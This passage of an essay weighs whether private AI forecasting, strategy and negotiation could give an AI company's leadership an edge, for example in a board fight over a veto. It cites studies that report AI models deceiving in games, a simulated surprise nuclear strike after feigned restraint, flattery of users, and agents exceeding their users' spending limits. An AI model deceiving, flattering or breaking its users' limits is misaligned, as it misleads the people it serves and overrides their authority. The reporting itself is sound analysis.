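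Somebody also has to choose the question. In Good Judgment's trials, AI wrote questions that assumed nonexistent data, had ambiguous answers or missed the political point. An accurate forecast of whether the board will vote in March does not help a chief executive who should have asked whether an investor will replace two directors in February. De Neufville adds that an event's probability is little help to people making a decision unless they also know why the event is likely and what would change that. He thinks AI could explain this better than human forecasters because it can keep answering follow-up questions cheaply.

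### What would happen if one acted differently?

A strategist most needs to know how an action would change the outcome, and the tests above do not measure how well AI predicts this. About a year before Alexander's November article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another occurs. The models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought that AI had probably improved since then but was still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test.

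Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead someone who is choosing what to do. Suppose a chief executive usually offers the board a concession when a vote looks hard to win. In hard votes, a concession raises the chance of winning from 20% to 30%, and in easy ones from 80% to 90%. If 80% of the votes with a concession are hard and 20% of those without one are, the chances of winning are

with a concession: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 90% = 42%,

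without one: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 80% = 68%.

A forecaster who knew only whether the executive had offered a concession would correctly predict fewer wins when one was offered, even though offering one adds 10 points in every vote. The executive needs a causal forecast, which compares the same vote with and without the concession.

AI may be able to approximate this by making many conditional forecasts that take account of other circumstances, such as how hard the vote is. People would find it tedious to work through a thousand combinations, but a model can do so at modest cost. At least one company already offers something similar, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. Testing it is difficult because a real vote happens only once. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change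 one decision and play on many times to see what difference it makes.

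## What is a small forecasting advantage worth in a contest?

The value of a better forecast depends on the decision it informs. If the chief executive in the board example would do the same thing whichever forecast was right, the better one has no value.

Suppose the chief executive can either call the vote or accept a compromise in which the board keeps its veto only over the most dangerous models. To the executive, winning the vote is worth 100, the compromise 60 and losing 0. If the chance of winning is *p*, calling the vote is worth 100 × *p* on average. It beats the compromise only when *p* is above a threshold of

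(60 − 0) ÷ (100 − 0) = 60%.

Say the public model puts the chance of winning at 50% and the private model, correctly, at 54%. Both forecasts favor the compromise, so the private model adds nothing. If the public model says 58% and the private one 62%, the executive calls the vote and gets 62 on average instead of 60. When the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the gain is

(distance from the better forecast to the threshold) × (value of winning − value of losing).

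Because the threshold lies between the two forecasts, a 4-point correction is worth at most 4% of the difference between winning and losing. If that difference is $1 billion, the correction is worth up to $40 million and costs only a few dollars. But the forecast only helps the executive decide whether to hold the vote, and doesn't make the directors easier to persuade.

### How much better could forecasts get?

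In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Daniel Reeves argues that most events people care about are roughly as hard to predict as next month's weather. For example, a game between two top teams is close to a coin flip. Knowing who plays at home helps a little, and studying the star players' social media adds a tiny bit more. Reeves expects AI to become only slightly better than the best human forecasters in the next couple of years, though he allows that a true superintelligence might be different. He also thinks AI will eventually far surpass people at most other things, so on his view we could infer little about its other abilities from a low ceiling in forecasting.

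His evidence is *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010), which covered more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films. For football, a formula using only the home team's usual advantage and each team's recent record typically missed the final margin by 13.7 points. The Las Vegas betting market, despite all the money and attention gamblers devote to football, typically missed by 13.3 points, only 3% less.

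The researchers had partly anticipated Scott Alexander's objection that leagues deliberately keep games close. When they looked only at games between a winning team and a losing team, the market's lead was still small. Nobody designs films to have unpredictable earnings, and there the market beat a simple formula by 6%. Alexander replies on Astral Codex Ten that this formula already used the number of screens that would show each film and the number of people searching for it online, which is enough to tell a blockbuster from an obscure independent film. The study is good evidence that a few easily obtained facts provide most of the accuracy. It is weaker evidence that forecasts can't get much more accurate, because the market and the formula could both be missing something that a better forecaster would see.

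In August 2026, Alexander tried to estimate the upper limit of AI forecasting skill from the size of past advances. He used a scale on which professional forecasters score about 35 and a perfect forecaster would score 100, then asked what probability the best possible AI would give, on average, to events that a market puts at 50% and that do happen.

| If the best possible AI beat the best people by as much as... | AI's score | AI's average forecast |
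|---|---|---|
| betting markets beat simple formulas in Reeves's study | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety, a team of elite forecasters, beats ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| the best possible chess play beats top human players | 85 | 62% |

These "anchors" are analogies, and the size of an advance in chess does not limit the size of one in politics. The chess anchor is also very sensitive to its inputs. Alexander reasons that top players are about three pawns short of perfect play, which is about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He therefore sets the forecasting ceiling by adding three times Samotsvety's lead over professional forecasters to its score. But he puts that score anywhere from 40 to 50, so the lead could be from 5 to 15 points and the ceiling from 55 to 95. Alexander calls the calculations "napkin math", admits that he relied increasingly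 on AI for them, and says the true gain could be completely different.

According to *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), there is a limit to how well social events can be predicted, but nobody knows where it is. Dan Schwarz, who runs FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, thinks there is a lot of room for improvement. In an interview published as The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he says that human superforecasters tend to disagree with him and that he has no proof.

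### A hundred bets and one vote

A small advantage is worth far more to someone who can use it repeatedly. The Kelly criterion, a betting formula from 1956, gives the share of their money that a gambler should stake each time to make it grow fastest in the long run. For bets at even odds, where a winner doubles the stake, the share is

*f* = 2*p* − 1,

where *p* is the true chance of winning. Assume that an insider knows *p* exactly and that rivals, who think the chance is 50%, keep accepting even odds. If the insider wins the expected number of 100 bets, their money grows by a factor of

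(1 + *f*)^(100*p*) × (1 − *f*)^(100(1 − *p*)).

| True chance of winning each bet | Share of money staked | Growth over 100 bets | Chance of ending with less money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 8% | 1.4-fold | 38% |
| 56% | 12% | 2.1-fold | 31% |
| 62% | 24% | 18-fold | 13% |

A gambler with a 12-point advantage earns far more than three times as much as one with a 4-point advantage, because a larger advantage makes it safe to stake more and each win increases the next stake. The gambler with the 4-point advantage still has a 38% chance of being behind after 100 bets.

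In a single contest the same advantage barely shows. Someone with a 54% chance of calling a vote correctly still has a 46% chance of being wrong, compared with 50% for someone who tosses a coin. An observer would need to see about 1,200 such bets to have an 80% chance of telling the two apart, or about 130 if the better forecaster were right 62% of the time. No company has that many board fights. Goel and colleagues similarly say of their own results that differences of a few percent add up in gambling and high-speed trading, but are unlikely to matter much in politics or business, where important events are infrequent and a forecast is only one part of a decision that can go wrong in other ways.

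The table uses Alexander's percentages, but it gives them a different meaning. His 54% is the average forecast for events that do happen, and the AI cannot know in advance which ones those are. Suppose half of the events happen, and a well-calibrated AI always says either ½ + *d* or ½ − *d*, each equally often. When an event happens, the AI will have given the higher forecast with probability ½ + *d* and the lower one with probability ½ − *d*. Its average forecast for those events is

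(½ + *d*)² + (½ − *d*)² = ½ + 2*d*².

This average is 54% when *d* is about 14 points, and 62% when *d* is about 24 points. With a 14-point advantage, a gambler's money would grow about 58-fold over 100 even bets. If Alexander's estimates are right, the best possible AI would therefore have a much larger advantage than "54% instead of 50%" suggests, and its forecast could be worth up to 14% of the stakes in a single vote.

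All of this assumes that the insider knows how good the forecasts are. A gambler who believes their chance of winning is 62% when it is really 54% will stake 24% of their money each time. After 100 bets with 54 wins, only about 36% of the money is left, even though the gambler had an advantage throughout. Traders often stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount to protect themselves from this error.

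### What AI traders have earned

Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that the founder of a forecasting company said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on real events. Alexander believes the story. *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (Agarwal 2026), written by an investor in the forecasting company Preseen, identifies the trader as Preseen's co-founder Theo Summer and gives the total as roughly $1.9 million. The founder and the investor both have a financial interest in Preseen, and similar traders who lost their money would not have made the news.

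A modest forecasting advantage would be enough to produce this result. At the growth rates in the table, turning $35 into $1.9 million would take about 375 bets with a 62% chance of winning each, or 3,400 with a 54% chance. Placing 3,400 bets over seven months would mean about 16 a day, and Alexander notes that an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week.

But the trader could not repeat this. Another 100,000-fold gain would produce $200 billion, and the founder told Alexander that his AI had already made the easy profits on Kalshi and that people with similar AIs were competing for the rest. FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* reports a February 2026 simulation of investing $100,000 according to the company's AI forecasts, using the real offers on Kalshi. The simulation found 24 worthwhile bets among 153 markets, but there were only enough offers to bet about half the money. The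 AI's forecast differed most from the market price, by 39 points, on the number of SpaceX launches in February, and the simulation could bet just $60 on it. With two days of the month left, a difference that large may also have been the AI's mistake.

Stock markets can absorb much more money. *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds* (2026) suggests that forecasts consistently a few percent better than most people's could earn billions there, compared with millions on prediction markets. FutureSearch told Alexander that it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio whose returns should not depend on whether the overall market rises. Schwarz is more cautious in the interview, saying that the portfolio, published in August 2025, had done extremely well over ten months, but that this shows only how good one older method was. He adds that the company's results on prediction markets vary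 wildly because it has made relatively few trades. In his view, most trading profits come from methods such as reacting first to news or exploiting price differences between markets, rather than from predicting the future better.

Ordinary AI models have done badly when trading on their own. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each and let them trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. The models could search the web and keep notes. All six lost between 16% and 31% of their money. On Polymarket, a similar exchange where they could choose from many more markets, they lost only 1.1% on average over a shorter period. Models that did more research did not perform better.

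The value of a forecast depends partly on how it is used. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) replayed its own AI trader's past forecasts with different betting rules. Staking $10 on every bet that looked profitable lost 10.7%. Staking more on the bets with the largest apparent advantage lost 55.5%, because some of the AI's most confident disagreements with the market were wrong. A rule that rejected doubtful bets and staked a quarter of the Kelly amount gained 15.9%. The test included only 58 bets, and the AI's forecasts were less accurate than always saying 50%, so the gain could easily be luck. An executive who is most impressed by a private model's forecasts when they differ from everyone else's could make the same mistake as the rule that lost the most.

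### Why politics is not a betting market

Political opponents can change the event being forecast, whereas a bet on an exchange may change the price but usually not the event. If the chief executive learns that a director is wavering and suddenly moves the vote forward, the other directors may guess why and call that director the same evening. A 62% chance of winning could be back to 50% by the time of the vote. The executive's advantage is also smaller if the opponents have already learned about the same director from a public model.

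A forecast can change an event by becoming known. A report that the plan will probably pass might win over directors who do not want to be on the losing side, or it might alarm opponents who had expected to win. An insider group with a private forecast can publish it if that would help and keep it quiet otherwise. Directors should therefore be suspicious of any forecast that management chooses to share.

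Speed helps when a decision must be made before others have understood the news. Schwarz describes a hedge fund that tried to judge whether breaking news was truly disruptive and trade on that judgment within 300 seconds. Goel and colleagues doubted that most decisions need such fast forecasts, but an amendment that appears hours before a vote is an exception. An AI can study it in minutes, before a team of human forecasters could organize its work. Public systems are fast too, so insiders gain from speed mainly against opponents who do not use those systems.

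Politics also includes many small decisions, such as which legislator to visit first or which clause of a bill to fight. AI forecasts are cheap enough to use for each of them. In 100 two-way choices, an adviser who is right 54% of the time makes four more good choices on average than someone who guesses, though luck typically moves the total by about five in either direction. These gains usually add up, but they can multiply when one success makes the next easier, as when a company helps a friendly legislator become chair of a committee.

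Many people would not know what to ask a forecaster. When Schwarz showed an early version of his to dozens of consumers and managers in 2023, he was shocked by how few could think of useful questions, even though they made decisions all day. Alexander expects a much better forecaster to help with this by suggesting better policies and noticing risks that nobody had thought to ask about. If he is right, such an AI would be worth more in a single contest than its forecasts on ready-made questions suggest, because its best contribution might be an option the executive had not considered.

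Secrecy makes it hard to know whether anyone already has such an advantage. Schwarz says hedge funds are so secretive that if one had learned to profit from superior forecasts, outsiders would probably never find out. He speculates that AI companies could use forecasts in disputes with the government, such as to predict whether an official would relent within three days if the company sent a letter or weakened a model. He says there may be no evidence of this.

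Secrecy also protects information, which can be worth more than a better model. The dispute between Reeves and Alexander is mostly about events that everyone can read the same news about. If an email in the company's files shows that a doubtful director has privately promised to vote yes, the chance of winning might rise from 50% to 90%. On the chief executive's scale, calling the vote would then be worth 90, compared with 60 for a compromise, and a public model would be good enough if it could read the email.

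## How good is AI at strategy against opponents?

Strategic advice is about which goals to pursue, in what order, when and with which allies, against people who will respond. A chief executive with a forecast that gives a 50% chance of winning the board vote, for example, still has to decide whether to present the proposal to the four doubters together or one at a time, and whether to approach an investor who could influence two of them but might warn the others. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, calls it a "dance of minds" in *Shall we play a game?* (2026), because each side has to work out what the other believes and intends.

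Strategic skill is harder to measure than forecasting. A forecaster can answer 500 questions with clear answers in one round, but a board fight happens once and takes months, and people may disagree about who won. An executive who wins the vote but drives out two respected directors might regret it a year later. A good plan can also fail through bad luck. Researchers therefore mostly use games and simulations, which they can repeat, or business trials, which they can score by profit.

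### Games of alliance and betrayal

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private before each round of moves, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Meta's AI system Cicero combined a language model for negotiating with a planning program that predicted other players' moves. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) reports that Cicero scored more than double the human average over 40 online games and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once.

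Cicero's success came mostly from moving its pieces well. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 more games with people who knew that some opponents were machines. Cicero won 20. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if it had only matched the human players. The researchers also recorded each person's planned moves before the talking began, to see which suggestions changed those plans. People adopted 10.9% of Cicero's suggestions and 21.1% of other people's. They also lied more to Cicero, in about 5% of their messages to it and 2% of their messages to one another. A chief executive who took the plan from an AI but did the talking themselves might avoid both problems.

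General-purpose chatbots can now play such games without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy, Paech and colleagues had each model play 20 games as France against six copies of a small model. Larger models generally did better, although the game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid. Instructions also mattered a great deal, as telling one small model to attack more raised its wins from 3 in 10 to 9 in 10.

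Negotiation seemed to hold some strong models back. OpenAI's o3 clearly outplayed the Chinese model Kimi K2 when players could not talk, but had no clear advantage when they could. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to take their territory. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) similarly found that o1, an earlier OpenAI model that planned well, played Diplomacy worse when negotiation was allowed.

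In a simpler game of conquest and shifting alliances, one model has played as well as people. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, ran 82 games in which one person faced three AI players. The people won 41.5% of the time. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played from the same starting positions, it won 44.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A mix of six models won 22%. The people were university students and faculty who played at most six games each, so the comparison is with ordinary players rather than experts.

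The models were softer negotiators than the people. Gemini accepted the first offer in about 80% of its deals, compared with 56% for people, and it promised military help about eight times as often. But O'Neill and colleagues corrected much of this with a few lines of instruction, which an executive could also give to a private model. In a larger set of games, telling a model to bargain harder raised its win rate from 22.2% to 30.9%, and telling it to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7%.

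### Simulated crises

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do, and then secretly chose an action that could differ from its announcement. No people played, so the results cannot show whether the models would beat human strategists.

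The best strategist depended on whether the game had a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and six of eight with one. In one game, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint and then launched a nuclear attack that its opponent had not predicted. The number of games was small, and those with deadlines also had different storylines. But most political contests have deadlines, so an adviser that did well in open-ended tests could give poor advice shortly before a vote.

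The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, from a minor one to complete surrender, and never chose any, even when losing. This would be a serious fault in an adviser to a chief executive who might need to give something up to get the fourth vote.

The design of a wargame, rather than the models playing it, may cause escalation. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Schneider and colleagues, 2024) found that all five of the older models it tested tended to escalate conflicts. But in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), when AI players could set their own aims and describe their moves freely, both sides found ways to avoid war. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they warn that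 most wargames have too few runs and too few controls to establish causes. If the assigned goal did cause the escalation, an executive who asks how to get the board to give up its veto may receive a more aggressive plan than one who asks what to do about the veto.

Another problem for executives who test a plan in a simulation is that a language model may decide both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. The plan may win only because the model shares the assumptions behind it. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) argues that nobody should base plans or policy on such wargames without auditable evidence that they are safe.

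### Advice to business owners

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs that tested whether an AI assistant would help their businesses. Those who had been doing well improved by about 15%, and those who had been doing badly got about 8% worse. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they chose and how they carried it out. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), by the same researchers, explains that the weaker owners followed generic or misleading suggestions because they lacked the judgment to reject them.

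Executives of a leading AI company are presumably like the stronger owners when they run their business, but they may be like the weaker ones when they first try to get a bill through a legislature.

AI can also replace some of the people a planner would otherwise need. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research, describes an experiment on real business problems in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it. An insider group with AI might therefore confide in fewer people who could object or talk to a journalist. Practicing with AI may also help. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), students who practiced with an AI system wrote business plans that scored 67.6%, compared with 60.5% for a comparison group of only 16 people. None of these trials included an opponent who studied the participants' plans in order to defeat them.

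### Better than experts at choosing experiments

The strongest evidence that AI can choose actions better than experts comes from AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems, such as improving how a language model is trained. They only designed experiments and interpreted the results. The same separate AI wrote and ran the code for everyone, so programming skill made no difference. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one powerful chip.

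The main measure is how quickly each side reaches the same result:

efficiency = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time.

If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's efficiency is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged an efficiency of 2.3 against the best human attempt on each problem, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

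This skill may not carry over to politics. The researchers chose the problems, whereas a strategist has to decide which problem is worth solving. A model could also score each attempt, usually within ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be due to chance, and the experts did not work under the same restriction. Models did worse than experts at a different task, judging research plans without running them. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human expert.

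Political opponents also learn from failed attempts. A bad experiment uses some computing time but doesn't affect the next one, while a clumsy approach to one director puts the others on guard. Models in TasteVal were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky result, because they rarely repeated an experiment. Relying on a single result could be damaging in politics, where repetition is usually impossible.

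### Where an AI adviser can go wrong

Chatbots may agree with a user's plan when they should criticize it, because AI companies train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward flattery. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a study of more than 100,000 comparisons between chatbots, found that people preferred substance to flattery by 2.5 to 1, yet training a model on their combined ratings would still teach it to flatter. Researchers quoted by Fortune (2026) say that a language model "is not the colleague who critically evaluates current ideas". An executive can partly correct for flattery by presenting the plan as a rival's and asking how to defeat it. But a small group that keeps its plan secret has fewer colleagues to raise the objections that the model leaves out.

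The adviser may also lack a crucial fact. In Payne's simulations, random accidents sometimes made a move more aggressive than the player had chosen. Only that player was told, so opponents could not distinguish an accident from an attack. An AI that reads all of a company's email may treat a director's absence from a meeting as a protest when the director was simply ill. It will also miss what two directors agreed over lunch unless someone tells it.

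Opponents may be able to predict an AI's strategic advice. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, asked several leading models to choose between opposing business strategies. The models mostly chose fashionable answers, such as long-term over short-term thinking, whatever the company's circumstances. Levina (2026) describes the choices as almost uniform across thousands of simulations.

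Suppose the chief executive can force the vote in March or May. The executive has a 30% chance of winning if opponents prepare for the right month and 60% if they prepare for the wrong one. If they guess the month correctly with probability *a*, the chance of winning is

*a* × 30% + (1 − *a*) × 60%.

That is 45% if they can only guess at random, and 33% if they are right 90% of the time. An executive whose adviser was this predictable would do better choosing at random. A private model offers some protection because opponents cannot ask it what it would recommend. But if models from different companies tend to recommend the same choices, opponents may be able to predict its advice well enough by asking a public one.

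Even excellent advice is useless to someone who rejects it. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), expert Diplomacy player Markus Zijlstra describes an unusual opening by Diplodocus, a Meta system that plays the version of the game without talking. Playing as Germany, normally a land power, Diplodocus built up a navy. Zijlstra still does not copy the full opening because relying so heavily on one ally feels "uncomfortably committal". An executive would find it even harder to risk a career on a plan that looks wrong.

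Someone who follows every suggestion also follows the bad ones. Suppose 70% of an adviser's suggestions are good, a good one gains 10 points, and a bad one loses 20. Someone who follows them all gains an average of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point per suggestion. With a better model, whose suggestions are good 75% of the time, they would gain 2.5. But someone who kept the first model and rejected two thirds of its bad suggestions and none of its good ones would gain 5. On these invented numbers, an experienced director would gain more from the public model than an uncritical executive would from the private one.

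### Reading everything

AI strategists could have an advantage over human teams even without brilliant plans, because thousands of copies could read every statute, court filing and donation record, and trace who has worked with whom. A human team has to guess where to look and may miss an important document. Forethought's argument about millions of copies rests partly on this breadth.

Suppose a company has 10,000 relevant documents, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of containing something that could change the outcome, such as a forgotten voting rule. People who read 500 of them have about a 10% chance of finding at least one. An AI that reads them all and misses nothing has an 86% chance. But if it also wrongly flags 1% of the other documents, it will produce about 100 false alarms for every two real finds. Somebody has to check every flagged document, so human judgment becomes the bottleneck.

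There is little direct evidence on how much breadth helps in political contests. TasteVal offers some indirect support, since its models did well without much originality. None of 540 of their solutions contained a component new to the research literature, and the better ones mostly combined known methods. But a large volume of reasoning doesn't guarantee insight. The models in Payne's simulations wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, three times the recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and still misread opponents at decisive moments.

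More computing power can also make up for an older model. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38% and its cost by 53%. That efficiency gain is equivalent to about 1.4 months of progress in models, but the margin of error includes no gain. If the estimate is right, a well-funded opponent could overcome a short private lead by buying more computing power, though an AI company can usually afford more than a board member or a small charity.

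Breadth probably matters more in a legislature with hundreds of members and thousands of pages of amendments than in a fight among seven directors, whose papers a good lawyer could read in a few weeks. In a legislative fight, opponents with a public model can search the same public records as the company, but not the company's own correspondence with legislators and their staff.

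## Does AI negotiate better terms than people do?

Most plans that depend on other people require somebody to agree to terms. The chief executive in the board example may have to offer a doubtful director something, and AI companies also bargain with suppliers, investors, merger partners and governments. Good terms save money, and some terms, such as board seats and vetoes, also determine who controls the company.

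### The range and the split

Suppose an AI company wants to rent a year of computing capacity from a data center operator. If the talks fail, the company can rent similar capacity elsewhere for $1 billion, so it should pay no more than that. This limit is its reservation value, the worst terms a negotiator would accept. The operator has another customer who would pay $800 million, so it should accept no less. The prices between these two limits form the range of possible agreement, and a deal gives the two sides $200 million of gains to share. At a price of $900 million, each gains $100 million.

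Haggling over the price only divides the $200 million between the two sides. Negotiation researchers call this claiming value, and they call finding terms that make the total larger creating value. Paying the whole rent in advance might cost the AI company $10 million in lost interest but save the operator $30 million in borrowing costs. If the company pays in advance and the price falls to $880 million, each side gains $110 million instead of $100 million.

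A model could be good at creating value in a negotiation but bad at claiming it, or the reverse. An insider group would want both skills, but only claiming value comes at the other side's expense.

### AI against people

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on exercises from business-school negotiation courses. In one exercise, students who had just finished such a course sold a small property to GPT-5, negotiating only the price. Over 68 negotiations, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gains and the students took the rest.

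GPT-5 always played the buyer, however, and no students played this exercise against each other for comparison, so the role may explain part of the result. In the benchmark's other price negotiation, which only AI systems played, one role had a large advantage. The researchers' ranking formula implies that two equally skilled systems would split the gains there about 62 to 38, as uneven as the split between GPT-5 and the students.

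In the second exercise, a recruiter and a candidate negotiated the salary, bonus, start date, location and other terms of a job offer. Students and GPT-5 each played both roles. The students had just been coached on this kind of negotiation, and GPT-5 had a scaffold that tracked what the other side seemed to want and planned each round. Across 40 negotiations, GPT-5 took 46.2% of the gains, which was statistically indistinguishable from half.

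To measure how well negotiators create value, Zhu and colleagues gave a similar job negotiation to 23 pairs of students and to pairs of copies of the same model. The table shows the average share of the largest possible total gain that pairs achieved when they reached a deal.

| Negotiators | Without the scaffold | With the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of students | 87% | – |
| GPT-5 | 96% | 97% |
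| Gemini 3 Pro | 95% | 95% |
| Grok 3 | 85% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 86% |

Without the scaffold, three of the 13 models did significantly better than the students and six did significantly worse. With it, five did significantly better and none did significantly worse. Since the scaffold mostly helped weaker models and its code is public, people with an older model could use something similar to partly catch up with an opponent who has private access to a better one. But two copies of the same model may find it unusually easy to cooperate, so a model might not create as much value when negotiating with a person.

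A Google DeepMind experiment has a similar limit. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 216 people trade colored chips in groups of three. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, but the value of the other colors differed from player to player, so a trade could benefit both sides. In the medium-difficulty version, groups of people achieved 59% of the best possible total gain, and groups of GPT-4o copies achieved 62%. A statistical program written for this game did better than both. It inferred what the other players valued from the trades they accepted and refused, and asked for more chips than it offered.

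GPT-4o did the opposite, often offering more chips than it requested, and other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted. People and AI never played each other, so their similar totals do not show that they would have been evenly matched. A person who noticed the model's generosity could have exploited it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but newer models have the same habit. The strongest model in O'Neill and colleagues' conquest game accepted the first offer in most of its deals.

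In a University of Osaka experiment, 78 participants bargained with either another person or GPT-5.4 over how to divide 100 points (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026, *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*). The first player proposes a split, the second can refuse and make a counteroffer, and the first can refuse that and make a final offer. Each refusal reduces the first player's points to 60% of their previous value and the second player's to 40%.

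If both players were purely selfish and reasoned backward from the last stage, an opening offer of 16 points should be enough. In the last stage, the first player could keep nearly all 100 points, worth 36 after two delays. In the middle stage, the second player would therefore have to offer 60 points, also worth 36 to the first player, and would keep 40, worth only 16. Almost nobody opened with an offer as low as 16. People offered an average of 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to the AI, while the AI offered exactly 40 in 253 of its 260 openings.

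The AI bargained poorly when it moved second. It rejected 41 opening offers, and in 40 of those cases its counteroffer would have earned it less than the offer it refused.

| Average points earned by the human player | Against a person | Against GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving first | 51.4 | 56.3 |
| Moving second | 38.0 | 36.7 |

The rules gave the first player a stronger position, which affected people's earnings much more than whether their opponent was a human or the AI. A person playing the AI earned about 20 points more by moving first than by moving second. Replacing a human opponent with the AI changed the person's earnings by at most 5 points.

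Fu and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment by Chen and Huang in which people playing retailers negotiated with AI suppliers. The results mostly resembled bargaining between people, except that the AI got higher prices when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only formal offers.

AI has matched trained students in negotiation and sometimes done better on price, but it has not shown the clear lead over people that it has in persuasion. All these experiments used models older than the best ones available in late 2026, and none tested them against people who negotiate mergers or billion-dollar contracts for a living. Zhu and colleagues, however, cite earlier research in which trained students negotiated about as well as professionals.

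### AI against AI

If both sides use AI, the gap between their systems matters more than whether either system could negotiate better than a person. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested such a gap with real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents, models that act on a user's behalf, then negotiated with one another for a week without asking for approval. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

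The company also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each about an eighth of the $20.05 average price. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did.

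The employees did not notice the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 who had each model once in the two mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. A board or supplier that gets slightly worse terms might not notice either, though a large deal leaves more evidence than the sale of a used bicycle, and bankers and lawyers can compare its terms with those of similar deals.

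Other evidence suggests the price difference can be smaller. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, 2025) reports simulated retail sales in which buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more and sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit. Both figures can describe the same price change, because if a seller's profit is a seventh of the price, a change of 2% in the price changes the profit by 14%. The agents also broke their users' limits. One agreed to pay $900 for a phone when the buyer wanted to spend $500.

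Instructions mattered little in Project Deal, where Anthropic employees who told their agents to bargain hard did not get significantly better prices. In a competition run by MIT researchers, instructions were the only difference between the agents. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, had 253 people write instructions for the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and then ran about 120,000 negotiations between the resulting agents. The published version covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). The results probably differ because the Anthropic employees mostly described a tone, while the best competitors wrote a complete procedure for their agents to follow.

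Agents told to be warm reached more deals but claimed less in each. Those told to be dominant claimed more per deal, though they created less value with the other side. An agent told to win by ruthless tactics did badly because others kept walking away. A more successful agent, "Therapist 2.0", was told to build rapport first and then use everything it learned to get the best terms.

The overall winner's instructions made it prepare before every negotiation by writing out its goals, the importance of each issue, its walk-away limit, the other side's likely priorities and a choice of strategies. The instructions also protected this analysis from opponents. The winner reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for claiming value and the 99th for creating it.

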